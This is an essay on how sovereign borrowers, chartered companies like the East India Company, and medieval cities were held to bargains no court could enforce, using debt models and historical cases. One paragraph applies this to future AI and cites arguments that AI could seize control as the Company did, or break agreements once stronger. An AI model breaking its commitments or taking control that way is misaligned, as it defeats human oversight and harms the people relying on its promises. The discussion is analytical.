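# How sovereign borrowers and chartered companies were held to their bargains, and what this suggests for AI agents stronger than states

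## Bargains with parties that no court can compel

For centuries kings, states and chartered trading companies borrowed money, signed treaties and bought privileges when no court could make them keep their promises. They broke many of those bargains and kept many others, and economists, historians and political scientists have tried to explain why they kept any. A chartered company owed its existence, and usually a monopoly, to a charter granted by a state. The best known is the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia and which ended up governing much of India.

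A loan shows the problem in its simplest form. The lender hands over money today, and the borrower promises to pay back more later. When repayment is due, the lender has already done its part and has nothing left to withhold. Thomas Hobbes described the general problem in 1651 when he wrote that whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform" (quoted in Klein and Leffler (1981), *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*). Lenders who foresee this don't lend, so borrowers who would have repaid go without. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, writes that people have to recognise that an exchange would benefit them both and be able to commit themselves to carrying it out.

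In ordinary business, buyers and sellers can rely on each other's promises because a court can enforce them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) illustrates this with a sale. If the buyer and seller don't trade, each ends with 1 unit of value, and if both perform, each ends with 3. A buyer who takes the goods without paying ends with 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a seller who takes the money without delivering ends with 5 and leaves the buyer with 0. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they never trade. If the injured party can sue, and the court makes the cheat pay damages and some of the litigation costs, a party who cheats ends with only 2. Each side then does better by performing, which still yields 3, so the sale goes ahead, usually without a lawsuit.

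In third-party enforcement, a court or other outside power makes a party keep its promise or penalizes it for a breach. A self-enforcing bargain needs no outsider, because each party would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) states that a party stops dealing if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from carrying on. Even firms that could sue each other rely on such bargains, because litigation is expensive, as Klein and Leffler point out, and the fear of losing repeat business may be the cheapest guarantee available. A king's creditors relied on the same fear, but had no court to turn to.

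### Sovereign immunity and the company-state

A company that tried to repudiate its debts (refuse to recognise them) would soon be in court, where a judge could make it hand over assets, restructure or close down. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer 2009) gives two reasons why states are different: few of a state's assets lie abroad, and it cannot credibly commit to surrender the ones at home. Sovereign immunity also protects states, because nobody can sue a state, or seize its property, in another state's courts without its consent. Lawyers derive this rule from the equality of states, reasoning that one state's courts should not judge an equal.

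Through the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, the rule was close to absolute and covered even ordinary commercial dealings between a government and a private foreigner. If a foreign state stopped paying a lender, his only legal remedies were to try that state's own courts or to persuade his own government to apply pressure. Governments saw an advantage in this because it kept private quarrels over money out of diplomacy. The United States narrowed the rule by statute in 1976 and Britain in 1978, but most of the famous bargains are older than that. A state can also waive its immunity by agreeing in a contract to submit disputes to a foreign court.

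Chartered companies had no such standing at home, but some acquired it in practice abroad. Historians use the term company-state for a chartered company that also governed territory, kept armies and made treaties. In 1788 Edmund Burke called the East India Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traces how it became a company-state, using the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The founding charter let the Company make laws and punish offenders. It gained the power to raise its own forces and to make peace with non-Christian rulers in 1661, received Bombay in 1669, could mint money by 1677, and began to tax Bengal in 1765.

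The Company was therefore legally a subject in London and something like a ruler in Asia, and its directors used both positions. When an unlicensed trader named Thomas Sandys prepared a voyage east, the Company had the Admiralty stop his ship on the Thames and won its case against him in 1683–84, as a well-connected English subject might have. Yet about two years later the directors, as quoted by Srivastava, held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament extended only to England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed. They also told their agents to obtain grants from the Mughal emperors, the dominant power in India, in the Company's name rather than the English nation's, so that the English government would gain no jurisdiction in Asia from the Company's agreements.

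### Three ways of outmatching an enforcer

One party outmatches another when the other cannot compel it. It may be immune in law, stronger in arms, or too far away to reach. People tend to conflate these advantages under the word "sovereign", but a party often has one without the others.

A state can be legally immune and still very weak. In 1870 a small state with no navy was as immune in a London court as France was, but its immunity did not protect it from a gunboat. Armed strength protects a party by making a judgment hard to enforce. If the loser refuses to comply, somebody has to take its property by force, and if its soldiers can beat the people sent to do so, the judgment is worth very little, however clear the law. Distance delays legal and military action without preventing either. Srivastava puts the voyage between Europe and Asia at about five months each way, so London waited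 most of a year for an answer to a question about events in Bengal. By then the treaty or war in question might be over.

The balance in the best-known cases ran as follows.

| Bargain | Who outmatched whom | In what respect |
|---|---|---|
| Philip II of Spain (reigned 1556–98) and the bankers who lent to him | The king outmatched the bankers | In law and in arms. No court could make him pay, and the bankers had no army. They could refuse him the next loan. |
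| Egypt and Britain, after Egypt stopped paying foreign creditors in 1876 | Britain outmatched Egypt | In arms. British troops occupied Egypt in 1882. |
| The East India Company and Parliament | Parliament outmatched the Company in England; the Company's men in India were often beyond Parliament's control | In law at home, where the Company depended on its charter. By distance in India. |
| The East India Company and Indian rulers, before 1757 | The rulers outmatched the Company | In arms on land. The Company traded under Mughal licence and showed the emperors formal deference. |
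| The East India Company and the rulers of Bengal, after 1757 | The Company outmatched the rulers | In arms. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and took over the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. |

Egypt shows what a strong creditor can collect from a weak debtor by armed force. Better evidence on how a weak party might bind a strong one comes from Philip II's bankers, who lent to a king they could not coerce, and from the Indian rulers who kept making agreements with the East India Company after Plassey. The Company's history also shows that the balance of power between two parties can reverse while their agreements formally remain in place. In 1717 the Company was negotiating with the emperor Farrukhsiyar for a licence to trade, and forty years later its army decided who governed Bengal.

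By 1800, according to Srivastava, the Company commanded a larger military force than England's. It still did not outmatch Parliament in arms, because its troops were in India and were no use in London, where its directors, shareholders and charter were.

### When a promise holds

Telser's rule, with one term added for assets that the other side can seize, gives a condition that covers all of these bargains. Write G for what a party gains by breaking its promise, v for what future dealings are worth to it each year, and K for what it would lose to seizure. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the party values a gain next year against the same gain now: at 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today. The party keeps its promise if

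G ≤ v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) + K, which is the same as G ≤ vδ/(1 − δ) + K.

Suppose a borrower would gain 100 by not repaying. Future dealings with lenders are worth 8 a year, starting next year, and the discount factor is 0.9, so those dealings are worth 8 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 72 today. The gain is larger, so the borrower defaults. Now suppose the lender holds collateral, an asset it may take if the borrower does not pay, and losing it would cost the borrower 30. Default then costs 102 in total, which is more than the gain, so the borrower repays.

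The result depends on how patient the borrower is. With no collateral, a discount factor of 0.93 would have been enough to secure repayment. At 0.8, the value of future dealings falls from 72 to 32, and the borrower defaults even with the collateral at stake. The discount factor depends on circumstances as well as temperament. A king who may die before he next needs a loan, or a minister who may be out of office by then, has good reason to value future dealings less.

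The condition works as written only if three things are true. First, the other side must notice the breach, which is easy with a missed payment and hard with a promise to govern fairly. Second, the 8 a year must be a real loss. If another lender would offer the same terms, the borrower loses nothing by cheating the first one. Third, the dealings must have no known last date. Panizza and colleagues explain that once the borrower no longer needs credit, it has no reason to repay, so nobody lends to it just before that point. It then has no reason to repay the loan before that one either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier loan. Collateral avoids this problem because the borrower stands to lose it whether or not there is a next loan.

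A lender can also reduce the left-hand side of the condition, the borrower's gain from cheating, by lending less at a time. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in "An Essay on Bargaining", a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, two donors have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million, because the other may not follow. If they split the gift into many small contributions and take turns, neither ever risks more than one of them. If the loan above could be split into ten instalments over the year, with the same total and each repaid before the next, the borrower could gain at most about 10 by cheating, while future dealings would still be worth 72. This does not work for a borrower who needs the whole sum at once, such as a king who has to pay an army before the campaigning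 season.

### Why a strong party may want to be bound

In the example without collateral, a sensible lender will not lend the 100 because the borrower is free to walk away, even though that freedom looks like an advantage to the borrower. The borrower can credibly promise to resist a temptation of at most 72. Putting 30 within the lender's reach raises that limit to 102, just above the 100 it wants to borrow.

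Schelling notes that textbooks list two privileges of a corporation, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. A firm that nobody can sue cannot make a promise that others will rely on, so it cannot borrow, sign a contract, or do business with anyone it might harm. The right to be sued may look like a liability once a suit comes, but beforehand it "was a prerequisite to doing business". He also gives the reverse case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the oath believable. One solution is for the prisoner to commit, in front of his captor, an act that would expose him to blackmail.

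The same logic applies to a state. Immunity makes it a less attractive borrower because it protects the state from its creditors. Panizza and colleagues report that governments issuing bonds under New York law now routinely waive whatever immunity that law leaves them. They do so because lenders want the waiver.

However, a borrower's wish to be bound is strongest before the money arrives and may vanish once the borrower has spent it, so a binding that the strong party can later undo at will is worth little to anybody. Schelling thought it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Being unable to make a binding promise is also sometimes a protection. A voter under a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so he cannot sell his vote and a bully gains nothing by threatening him. A strong party may therefore want to be able to bind itself in some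 matters but not in others.

Writers on AI cite these cases because they expect a similar gap in power between humans and future AI systems. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that constraining a far stronger agent is an old problem, and models an AI that no third party can hold to a contract. Salib and Goldstein note that no court could enforce a promise of peace between humanity and an AI able to destroy it, since the courts might not survive a breach. Miller (2026), in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, warns that AI systems could gain control as the East India Company did when it went from trader to ruler. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the hope of a binding deal, arguing that a superintelligence would have no reason to honour an agreement it made when it was weaker.

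## Reputation and the wish to borrow again

Government revenue rises and falls with harvests, export prices and wars. A government that can borrow abroad does not have to cut spending every time revenue drops. In *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981), the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz built a theory of sovereign lending on this fact. They assumed that lenders could punish a defaulting government only by refusing it credit, and would do so forever. The government would then have to get through every later slump on that year's revenue. Panizza and colleagues explain that under these assumptions the fear of losing credit is enough to make a government repay, up to a certain level of debt.

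K is now zero in the condition set out earlier, so repayment depends entirely on v, the yearly value of future dealings. Here v is the value of steadier spending, which is higher for a country whose income swings widely. Such a country can therefore credibly promise to repay more.

Eaton and Gersovitz already saw two problems with the threat to refuse credit for ever. First, carrying it out hurts lenders as well, since both sides would gain from a new loan after a default. A government that expects lenders to relent therefore has less to fear. Second, a government can prepare for bad years by saving instead of borrowing.

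### Defaulting and banking the money

Saving turned out to be the more serious problem. In *Sovereign Debt* (1988; journal version 1989), Bulow and Rogoff proved that a small country cannot borrow on a reputation for repayment alone.

Suppose interest is 5 per cent and good and bad years alternate. The country owes 100 at the end of each bad year and 80 at the end of each good one. During a good year the 100 grows to 105 with interest, and the country pays 25 to bring it down to 80. During a bad year the 80 grows to 84, and the country borrows 16, which takes the debt back to 100. The country therefore pays 25 when it has money to spare and receives 16 when it is short.

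Now suppose the country defaults in a good year, when it owes most. Its creditors get nothing and never lend to it again. It puts the 25 it would have paid them into a bank abroad, also at 5 per cent, and a year later has 26.25. It withdraws 16, the amount it would have borrowed, and has 10.25 left. It gets through the bad year as well as it would have with the loan, and it is richer.

It can repeat this indefinitely, and it does not even need to save the whole 25.

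| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| If it keeps to the loan | Pays 25. Debt falls from 105 to 80. | Borrows 16. Debt rises from 84 to 100. |
| If it has defaulted | Banks 20 and spends the other 5. | Withdraws the deposit, now 21. Uses 16 in place of the loan and spends the other 5. |

The defaulter has 5 more to spend every year, for ever. At 5 per cent interest, 5 now and 5 in every later year are together worth 105 today, the same as the debt it defaulted on.

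The timing of the default matters, because if the country had defaulted at the start of a bad year, it would have lost a loan of 16 and had no savings to replace it. The proof therefore starts when debt is at its ceiling (strictly, when it is largest in relation to the country's future income). From then on, the country needs savings equal to 100 minus whatever it would have owed under the loan. That amount is never negative, so the country never has to borrow. Lenders who can work this out will not let the debt reach 100. But the country can do the same thing at any lower ceiling, so lenders cannot sustain any ceiling above zero.

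Real income is less regular than this, so Bulow and Rogoff let the country buy a "cash-in-advance contract", which is insurance with the whole premium paid up front. The country pays a foreign investor now and receives a sum next year that depends on how bad the year was. Because the country never has to pay again, the investor does not need to trust it. The bank deposit is the simplest contract of this kind.

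The proof needs the following premises:

- The country prefers more to less. Lenders need to know nothing else about its tastes.
- The market value of all its future income is finite. This rules out a scheme in which the country pays each lender by borrowing more from the next one for ever, and it guarantees that debt has a ceiling.
- The country is small and foreign investors compete for its business, so it can buy whatever one lender provides from another at the market price. If changing lenders is costly, the country can credibly promise to repay up to that cost, which Bulow and Rogoff thought small beside most countries' debts.
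- Everyone can see how good or bad the year was and what the country did about it, and contracts can depend on the same events as the loan did.
- Creditors have no rights after a default. They cannot seize the country's deposits or interfere with its trade.
- Investors abroad will take a defaulter's money and can bind themselves to return it, because courts in their own countries enforce their promises.

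Bulow and Rogoff's proof does not cover private information, which they acknowledged could cause trouble. If outsiders cannot see how much the country invests, a default may lead them to suspect that it has let its economy run down, and they will then charge it more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff doubted that this mattered much, since the big risks to a small country, such as the price of its exports, are public, and its leaders probably know no more about them than its main lenders do.

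A second theorem drops the premise that creditors have no rights. If creditors can penalise a defaulter, for example by seizing its shipments, the country can borrow at most the expected present value of those penalties. A good repayment record does not raise this limit. In the terms used earlier, K can support lending but v cannot. Bulow and Rogoff believed that lending to poor countries worked this way in practice. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) cites an estimate by Peruvian officials that getting round trade sanctions after a total default would cost Peru 10 to 15 per cent of the value of its trade.

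The theorem also assumes that the 20 stays in the bank. In a model by Manuel Amador, which Panizza and colleagues describe, rival parties take turns in office. Each would rather spend now than leave savings for its rivals, but each also expects to return to power and wants to be able to borrow then. A country run this way never has the cash to insure itself, so the threat of losing credit does give it enough reason to repay. This seems to describe many governments fairly well, although it means that the country's creditworthiness depends on its inability to save.

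### Who will hold a defaulter's savings

When the country deposits 20 with a foreign bank for a year, the bank holds money it has yet to repay, as the country did when it took out the loan. Bulow and Rogoff assume that a court will make the bank repay. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) drops this assumption. In its model nobody can make anybody pay, so a country that has cheated its lender has to find someone else who will return its savings voluntarily.

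That alone is not enough to sustain lending, because the country could still switch lenders. It might refuse to pay the 25, then borrow 16 from a newcomer in the bad year. Kletzer and Wright prevent this with a rule they call "cheat the cheater". When the country misses a payment, all lenders stop paying it until it pays the original lender enough to give him the whole gain from resuming the relationship. Suppose a newcomer breaks this rule, lending 16 and expecting 17 back in the following good year. When the 17 falls due, the original lender offers to take the country back for 12. The country saves 5 by accepting, so it pays him and cheats the newcomer. A newcomer who can foresee this does not lend.

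The rule also resolves the worry about permanent exclusion. The country ends up no better off than if nobody ever lent to it again, but the original lender profits from starting again on these terms and has no reason to soften them, so his threat to impose them is credible.

For the rule to work, all lenders must know who lent first and whether the country has settled with that lender. Kletzer and Wright suggest that the real purpose of a written loan contract with a sovereign is to make the relationship known to other lenders, who do not need to know what the two parties privately expect of each other.

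Whether all this answers Bulow and Rogoff depends on where a defaulter can put its money. A modern state has fairly safe places to keep it. Panizza and colleagues report that the United States and comparable countries typically protect a foreign central bank's reserves from creditors by law, and that some governments have moved assets to the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland for further protection. A state with such an account can save without relying on anyone's goodwill. Kletzer and Wright's assumption fits better where the bankers, too, are beyond the reach of any court the borrower could use.

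### Damage to other dealings

A default may also hurt the country outside the loan market. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe developed this idea in 1990s work that Panizza and colleagues summarise. In their model, honest governments always pay, opportunistic ones pay only when it suits them, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. If the government deals only with lenders, the Bulow–Rogoff result still holds. An opportunistic government will sooner or later default and save, lenders will eventually recognise that it is opportunistic, and if the relationship lasts long enough nobody lends.

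Now suppose the government also needs the trust of its workers, who watch how it treats its lenders. A default makes them think it is probably the opportunistic kind, so they become less willing to rely on its promises. Savings abroad can't replace this trust the way they can replace a loan. The country in the example gained 105 by defaulting. If the default also cost it 6 a year in its dealings with workers or foreign firms, starting the next year, those losses would have a present value of 120, and it would do better to pay.

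Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for something similar in 1988. They wrote that if a default set off a trade war, fear of the trade war could support some lending, but only up to the losses it would cause. The two pairs of economists agree on the logic and differ mainly over how large such damage is likely to be. The damage depends on what outsiders can reasonably infer from a default. A government that cheats foreign lenders may be scrupulous with its own pensioners, because they vote. If people know this, pensioners can infer very little about their own payments from a default on foreign bonds.

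### Defaults that lenders excuse

In 1988, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck offered another account, which distinguishes excusable default from repudiation. In their view, the written contract, with its fixed payments, is only a formality, and both sides understand that the country will pay more in good times and less in bad ones. A government that stops paying after a disaster keeps its reputation because its lenders expected this, but it loses its reputation if it refuses to pay in a boom.

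Long-run returns fit this account quite well. Kletzer and Wright report that payments on sovereign loans in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries fell far short of what the contracts required in an overwhelming number of cases. Yet lenders' average returns compared favourably with those on their own governments' bonds. The simplest explanation is that lenders expected some defaults and charged for them in advance.

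Excusable default explains why a government that has stopped paying may be able to borrow again. But it does not exempt reputation from the theorem, because the proof covers every pattern of payments, including those that excuse the country from paying in bad years. The theory also places the temptation to default in good years, whereas most real debt crises come when a country is doing badly. In the worked example, the country is due to receive 16 in a bad year, so it has nothing to default on, and it gains by defaulting in a good year, when it is due to pay 25.

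### Bulow and Rogoff's reply

Bulow and Rogoff restated their position in *Why do countries repay their debts?*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2015 during the Greek and Argentine debt negotiations. They argued that if reputation explained repayment, it would not matter which country's law governed a bond. In the Greek restructuring, the official lenders (the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the European Commission) could impose a 53.5 per cent write-down on private holders of bonds under Greek law, but could not force a significant one on bonds under British law. Unexpected US court rulings in favour of Argentina's creditors also made investors think a default much more likely, which they would have had no reason to do if courts were irrelevant.

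They also argued that countries don't borrow when reputation models predict they should. A country that borrows to even out its spending should borrow in bad years and repay in good ones, but many countries borrow as much as they can whenever they can, and lenders offer more when the economy is strong. Panizza and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from work by Eduardo Levy-Yeyati, who found that private lending to developing countries' governments rises in good times, while lending by other governments and international institutions rises in bad times. This counts against most reputation models, including Kletzer and Wright's, because they assume that a country repays to protect its ability to keep its spending steady.

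The benefit of steadier spending also usually comes out too small to support the debts countries actually have. Economists who fit the Eaton–Gersovitz model to data therefore tend to add a direct penalty for default, and Bulow and Rogoff note that this penalty typically determines how much the model country can borrow.

Bulow and Rogoff conceded that neither approach captures everything and that a decisive test is probably out of reach. They also accepted that a default can affect a state's other relationships, as with Greece and its membership of the European Union. Their evidence from Greece and Argentina strongly supports the view that law matters once a state has agreed to be sued, but it can't show whether lending would survive without legal enforcement. Testing that would require borrowers whom creditors could neither sue nor harm.

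### The American states in the 1840s

U.S. states borrowed heavily at home and abroad in the 1820s and 1830s to build canals and railroads and to set up banks. Nine of them defaulted in the early 1840s.

English (1996) points out in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* that foreign creditors had almost no way to put pressure on the US states. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution kept them from obtaining payment through the federal courts. Trade or military sanctions would not have worked because each state was part of a large and economically integrated nation. Blockading Pennsylvania, for example, would have meant confronting the whole United States.

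With K near zero, Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem implies that these states would have been unable to borrow, and would not have repaid any loans they did get. Yet most eventually repaid in full. English concludes that they apparently did so to keep their access to capital markets.

However, *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure* counts four American states that ultimately repudiated all or part of their debts and three that substantially renegotiated theirs. It traces the differences between states to taxation. States on the developed eastern seaboard had been able to avoid politically damaging property taxes, while frontier states depended heavily on them. Pennsylvania and Maryland stopped paying only because their new taxes were slow to take effect. Several southern states had issued bonds for banks on the understanding that the banks would service them, and often repudiated the debt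 when the banks failed.

Reputation was therefore not the only influence on which states paid, and a state where new taxes were politically possible could protect its reputation more easily. Even so, the states' record is the best historical evidence that a borrower may repay creditors who cannot force it to. The states had borrowed mostly to build, and a state that expected to keep building had good reason to care about the interest rate on its next loan. They may also have worried about what people other than bondholders thought of them, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, and nine defaults are too few to separate that motive from the wish to borrow again.

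### What investors remembered

If governments repay to protect their reputations, investors must keep track of how governments behave and use that record when deciding whether to lend. Bulow and Rogoff doubted that investors did this. They cited two historical studies from 1987, one by Barry Eichengreen and one by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, which found that a country's repayment record had little bearing on its ability to borrow later.

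In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of lending to governments, the political scientist Michael Tomz concluded instead that concern for reputation sustains lending and repayment. In his theory, investors form an expectation of each government, and its reputation changes only when it does something they did not expect. A government improves its reputation if it keeps paying through a slump, when investors think it will stop. Defaulting in a boom damages its reputation, but defaulting in a slump may do little harm if investors expected no better. The theory also covers how investors treat first-time borrowers and how a borrower's access to credit changes as it builds a record. Tomz reached his conclusion by testing these predictions against rival explanations, including the threat of gunboats.

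His account could explain why the earlier studies found so little. A simple count of past defaults includes those that didn't surprise investors, and on Tomz's theory only the surprises should matter. Investors also seem to have good reason to be wary of newcomers. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, in *Sovereign Haircuts*, studied two centuries of creditor losses and found that when first-time issuers default, their creditors suffer significantly larger haircuts (the share of a debt's value that creditors lose). Haircuts were largest after wars, revolutions and the break-up of empires.

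Other historians think investors watched the banks that sold the bonds at least as closely as the governments that issued them. Flandreau and Flores (2007), in *Bonds and Brands*, studied the 1820s, when many foreign governments were new to the market and investors knew little about them. They argue that investors relied on the reputation of the bank selling the bonds, and that this produced a two-tier bond market.

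Indarte (2021), in *Bad News Bankers*, measured the effect for a later period, using data on individual bonds and defaults from 1869 to 1914. When one government defaulted, the prices of other governments' bonds moved with the defaulter's, and the link was six times stronger if the same British merchant bank had underwritten both. Investors apparently took a default as a sign that the bank was less willing or able to pick good borrowers and discipline them. The bank therefore had reason to monitor governments and put pressure on them. An investor in London had no power over a distant government, but he could stop buying from the bank, which had some influence over the government. In these cases reputation constrained governments partly through a middleman who was much easier to punish than the governments themselves.

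### Defaults since 1970

Earlier studies of sovereign default could miss new borrowing, because they used national totals and counted a country as back in the market only when its total debt to private foreigners rose. A country that borrowed $50 million from one bank while repaying $80 million to others would have looked shut out. Until recently, most economists believed that a defaulting country could not borrow abroad for years. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, tested this belief with confidential World Bank records of all 54,881 loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies took from private foreign lenders between 1970 and 2020. The records identify 1,886 separate lenders.

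The median exclusion after a default lasted 9 months when measured lender by lender, and 36 months when measured with national totals. About 61 per cent of defaulters borrowed again within a year, and more than three quarters did so before reaching a final settlement with their old creditors. Within a year of default, 45 per cent had a loan from a lender to whom they owed nothing, so the new lending was not just old lenders advancing money to cover the interest owed to them. Ecuador kept finding new lenders after it defaulted in 1999, and in 2003 and 2004 it took large syndicated loans led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA, but the national totals make it look as if nobody lent to it until 2005.

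Countries that defaulted still lost much of their access to foreign credit. On average, more than half of a country's private foreign lenders never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 per cent on average and by about 90 per cent in the fourth year, and took more than a decade to recover fully. The lenders who remained were increasingly specialists in distressed countries. Interest rates on the new loans rose only moderately, so the main penalty for default was reduced borrowing.

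This makes the penalty much weaker than the one Eaton and Gersovitz assumed. In the earlier example, future dealings were worth 8 a year to the borrower, or 72 in all at a discount factor of 0.9. If it defaults and loses 53 per cent of that yearly value for ten years and nothing afterwards, its total loss is about 25, which is the most it could credibly promise to repay on reputation alone. Graf von Luckner and Horn also find that, in a standard model of sovereign debt, exclusions as short as those they measured cannot support the debts countries actually have.

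The results also fit poorly with other theories. New lenders lent to some countries that had not settled with their original lenders, which does not happen in Kletzer and Wright's model. They did so despite the chance that old creditors would claim the repayments in court, a risk that Bulow and Rogoff argued in 2015 keeps new lenders away. The countries that remained shut out for years had typically imposed very heavy losses on their creditors, about 90 per cent in Mauritania's case and 80 per cent in Albania's. Lenders stayed away from Albania even though it defaulted in 1991 during a severe political crisis, which might have seemed a good excuse.

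Graf von Luckner and Horn explain the pattern with a model in which lenders differ in how much risk they will accept. After a default only the specialists stay, and the country has to borrow from them and repay them for a time before the others come back. This is plausible, but the figures do not prove that lenders left because they trusted the government less. Defaults usually come with recessions and political trouble, which would drive some lenders away anyway, and Graf von Luckner and Horn acknowledge that their estimate of how many lenders leave cannot separate these effects from a loss of trust.

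Other recent work disagrees about how default is penalized. An IMF article (2015) describes research by Catão and Mano, who found that defaulters pay a larger interest premium, and for longer, than earlier studies had suggested. The article concluded that this is enough to explain why most governments try hard to avoid default. In *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt tested four explanations against each other on developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015. Reputation and the spread of crises from other countries had the largest effects, and he found less convincing evidence for punishment or domestic politics. This roughly reverses Bulow and Rogoff's ranking, and the data come from a period when creditors were increasingly able to sue.

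*Creditors' Seniority and Sovereign Risk* (Ferrero, Kambou and Keita, 2026) compared how much of each creditor group's lending was in default across 119 low-income and emerging countries between 1980 and 2022. On average, countries in difficulty put debts to the IMF and the World Bank first, ahead of debts to other governments. The wish to borrow again would explain this well. Official lenders tend to lend more when private lenders pull back, so a country that defaults on the IMF may lose the one lender still willing to help in the next crisis. Bulow and Rogoff's proof assumes that the country can always replace a lender at the market price, and here it probably cannot. On the other hand, paying the IMF on time is not much of a sacrifice if the IMF is lending the country at least as much as it collects. Bulow and Rogoff made this point about Greece, whose official creditors required little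 net repayment for long periods and sometimes lent more than they collected.

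## Collective refusal to lend or trade

Collective refusal is an agreement among lenders or traders that none of them will deal with a party that has cheated one of them. If the agreement holds, the cheat loses its dealings with all of them and not just with its victim, so v in the condition set out earlier becomes much larger. A lender who turns a defaulter away because he expects to lose his money needs no such agreement, and he will lend again as soon as the terms are good enough. The hard part of collective refusal is getting people to keep the agreement, which requires them to turn down profitable business to punish a wrong done to somebody else.

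### Why one merchant's threat fails

Medieval rulers promised foreign merchants safety to attract trade, but once the merchants had arrived, rulers were tempted to rob them or let others do so. In Boston, England, in or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants then broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them and took their money and silver. Rulers were stronger than the merchants in law and in arms. Fortifications favoured the defender, so a merchant's home town could rarely punish a distant port by attacking it, and the merchants' main way to retaliate was to stay away.

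In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model of when this threat works. Greif later set it out in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. In the model, a city taxes the goods that merchants bring and pays to protect them. Each extra merchant adds less trade than the one before, and at the most profitable level of trade, one more merchant would add no profit.

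Suppose that level is 100 merchants, who trade goods worth 1,000 a year. (The figures here assume that x merchants trade goods worth 20x − x²/10.) The city takes 15 per cent of that value in tax and spends 10 per cent of it on protection, which leaves the city 50 a year. Its discount factor is 0.9.

If the city stops protecting one merchant, it saves 1. He never comes back, but the other 99 still trade goods worth 999.9, so the city loses only 0.005 a year, or 0.045 in present value. It therefore gains by cheating him. If he warns three friends and all four stay away, the present value of the loss rises to 0.72, which is still less than the 1 it saved.

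The general argument needs only a little algebra. Write f(x) for the value of trade with x merchants, τ for the tax rate and c for the cost of protection. If the city cheats a small share ε of the merchants, it saves εcf(x) now. If only those merchants leave, the present value of what it loses is

ε(τ − c)xf′(x) × δ/(1 − δ),

where f′(x) is the trade that one more merchant adds. At the most profitable level f′(x) is zero, so the loss is zero too, however patient the city is. Word of mouth multiplies the loss by the number of people each victim warns, but a multiple of zero is still zero. (With only 100 merchants, enough friends would make a difference. The proof treats each merchant as a negligible part of the whole.)

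Now suppose a guild, an association of merchants, can call an embargo that everyone obeys. The city would save 100 by cheating all the merchants but lose 50 a year for ever, a loss worth 450 today. In symbols, it keeps its promise if c ≤ (τ − c)δ/(1 − δ). The guild doesn't need good information, because even a 1 in 100 chance of finding out that the city has cheated one merchant gives the city an expected loss of 4.5, against a saving of 1.

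The remaining problem is why the merchants would obey. Few merchants come during an embargo, so each one matters to the city, which has good reason to treat him well. A merchant who knows this will be tempted to break the embargo. In the example, about 87 merchants could trade safely during the embargo, each protected only by his own threat to leave. The embargo would then cost the city less than 1 a year. A guild that can only make announcements may therefore deter nobody, so it needs some way to punish its own members.

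Many guilds could punish members who broke an embargo. A guild often controlled retail trade in its home town and exempted its members from tolls there, and a member who broke the embargo could lose these privileges. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban could no longer sell, lodge or eat with other merchants.

The model also explains why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, letting them hold their own courts and elect their own consuls even when the merchants could not force them to. This would be puzzling if guilds existed only to win better terms from rulers, but in the model a ruler who faces an organised guild can make promises that merchants believe, and so collects more tax. Edward I of England complained in 1283 that many merchants were staying away because their property was not safe.

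In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, however, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) reworked the model and concluded that guilds had to limit their membership but did not need to force their members to observe embargoes.

### Three boycotts of Bruges

German merchants boycotted the Flemish city of Bruges three times in eighty years, and their success depended on how well they were organised. The city had more legal and military power than they did within its walls.

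In 1280, after repeated abuses, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to Aardenburg. Two years later Bruges agreed to new terms and the Germans returned. The city then kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. The Kontor, the German merchants' association in Bruges, included only the merchants who were there. It could not punish a merchant in Germany who shipped goods to Bruges during a boycott, so the city had little reason to fear the Kontor.

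The German towns gradually closed this gap. In 1284 they embargoed Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns expelled its merchants from every Kontor. In 1307 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. They reached an agreement in 1309, which Bruges respected, and trade grew for the next fifty years.

The last of the three boycotts began in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. By then the towns had formed a league, the Hansa, which threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke the boycott. Bruges tried to split its opponents by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Cologne, a league member, refused the offer, though Kampen, which did not belong to the league, accepted. Bruges settled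 in 1360.

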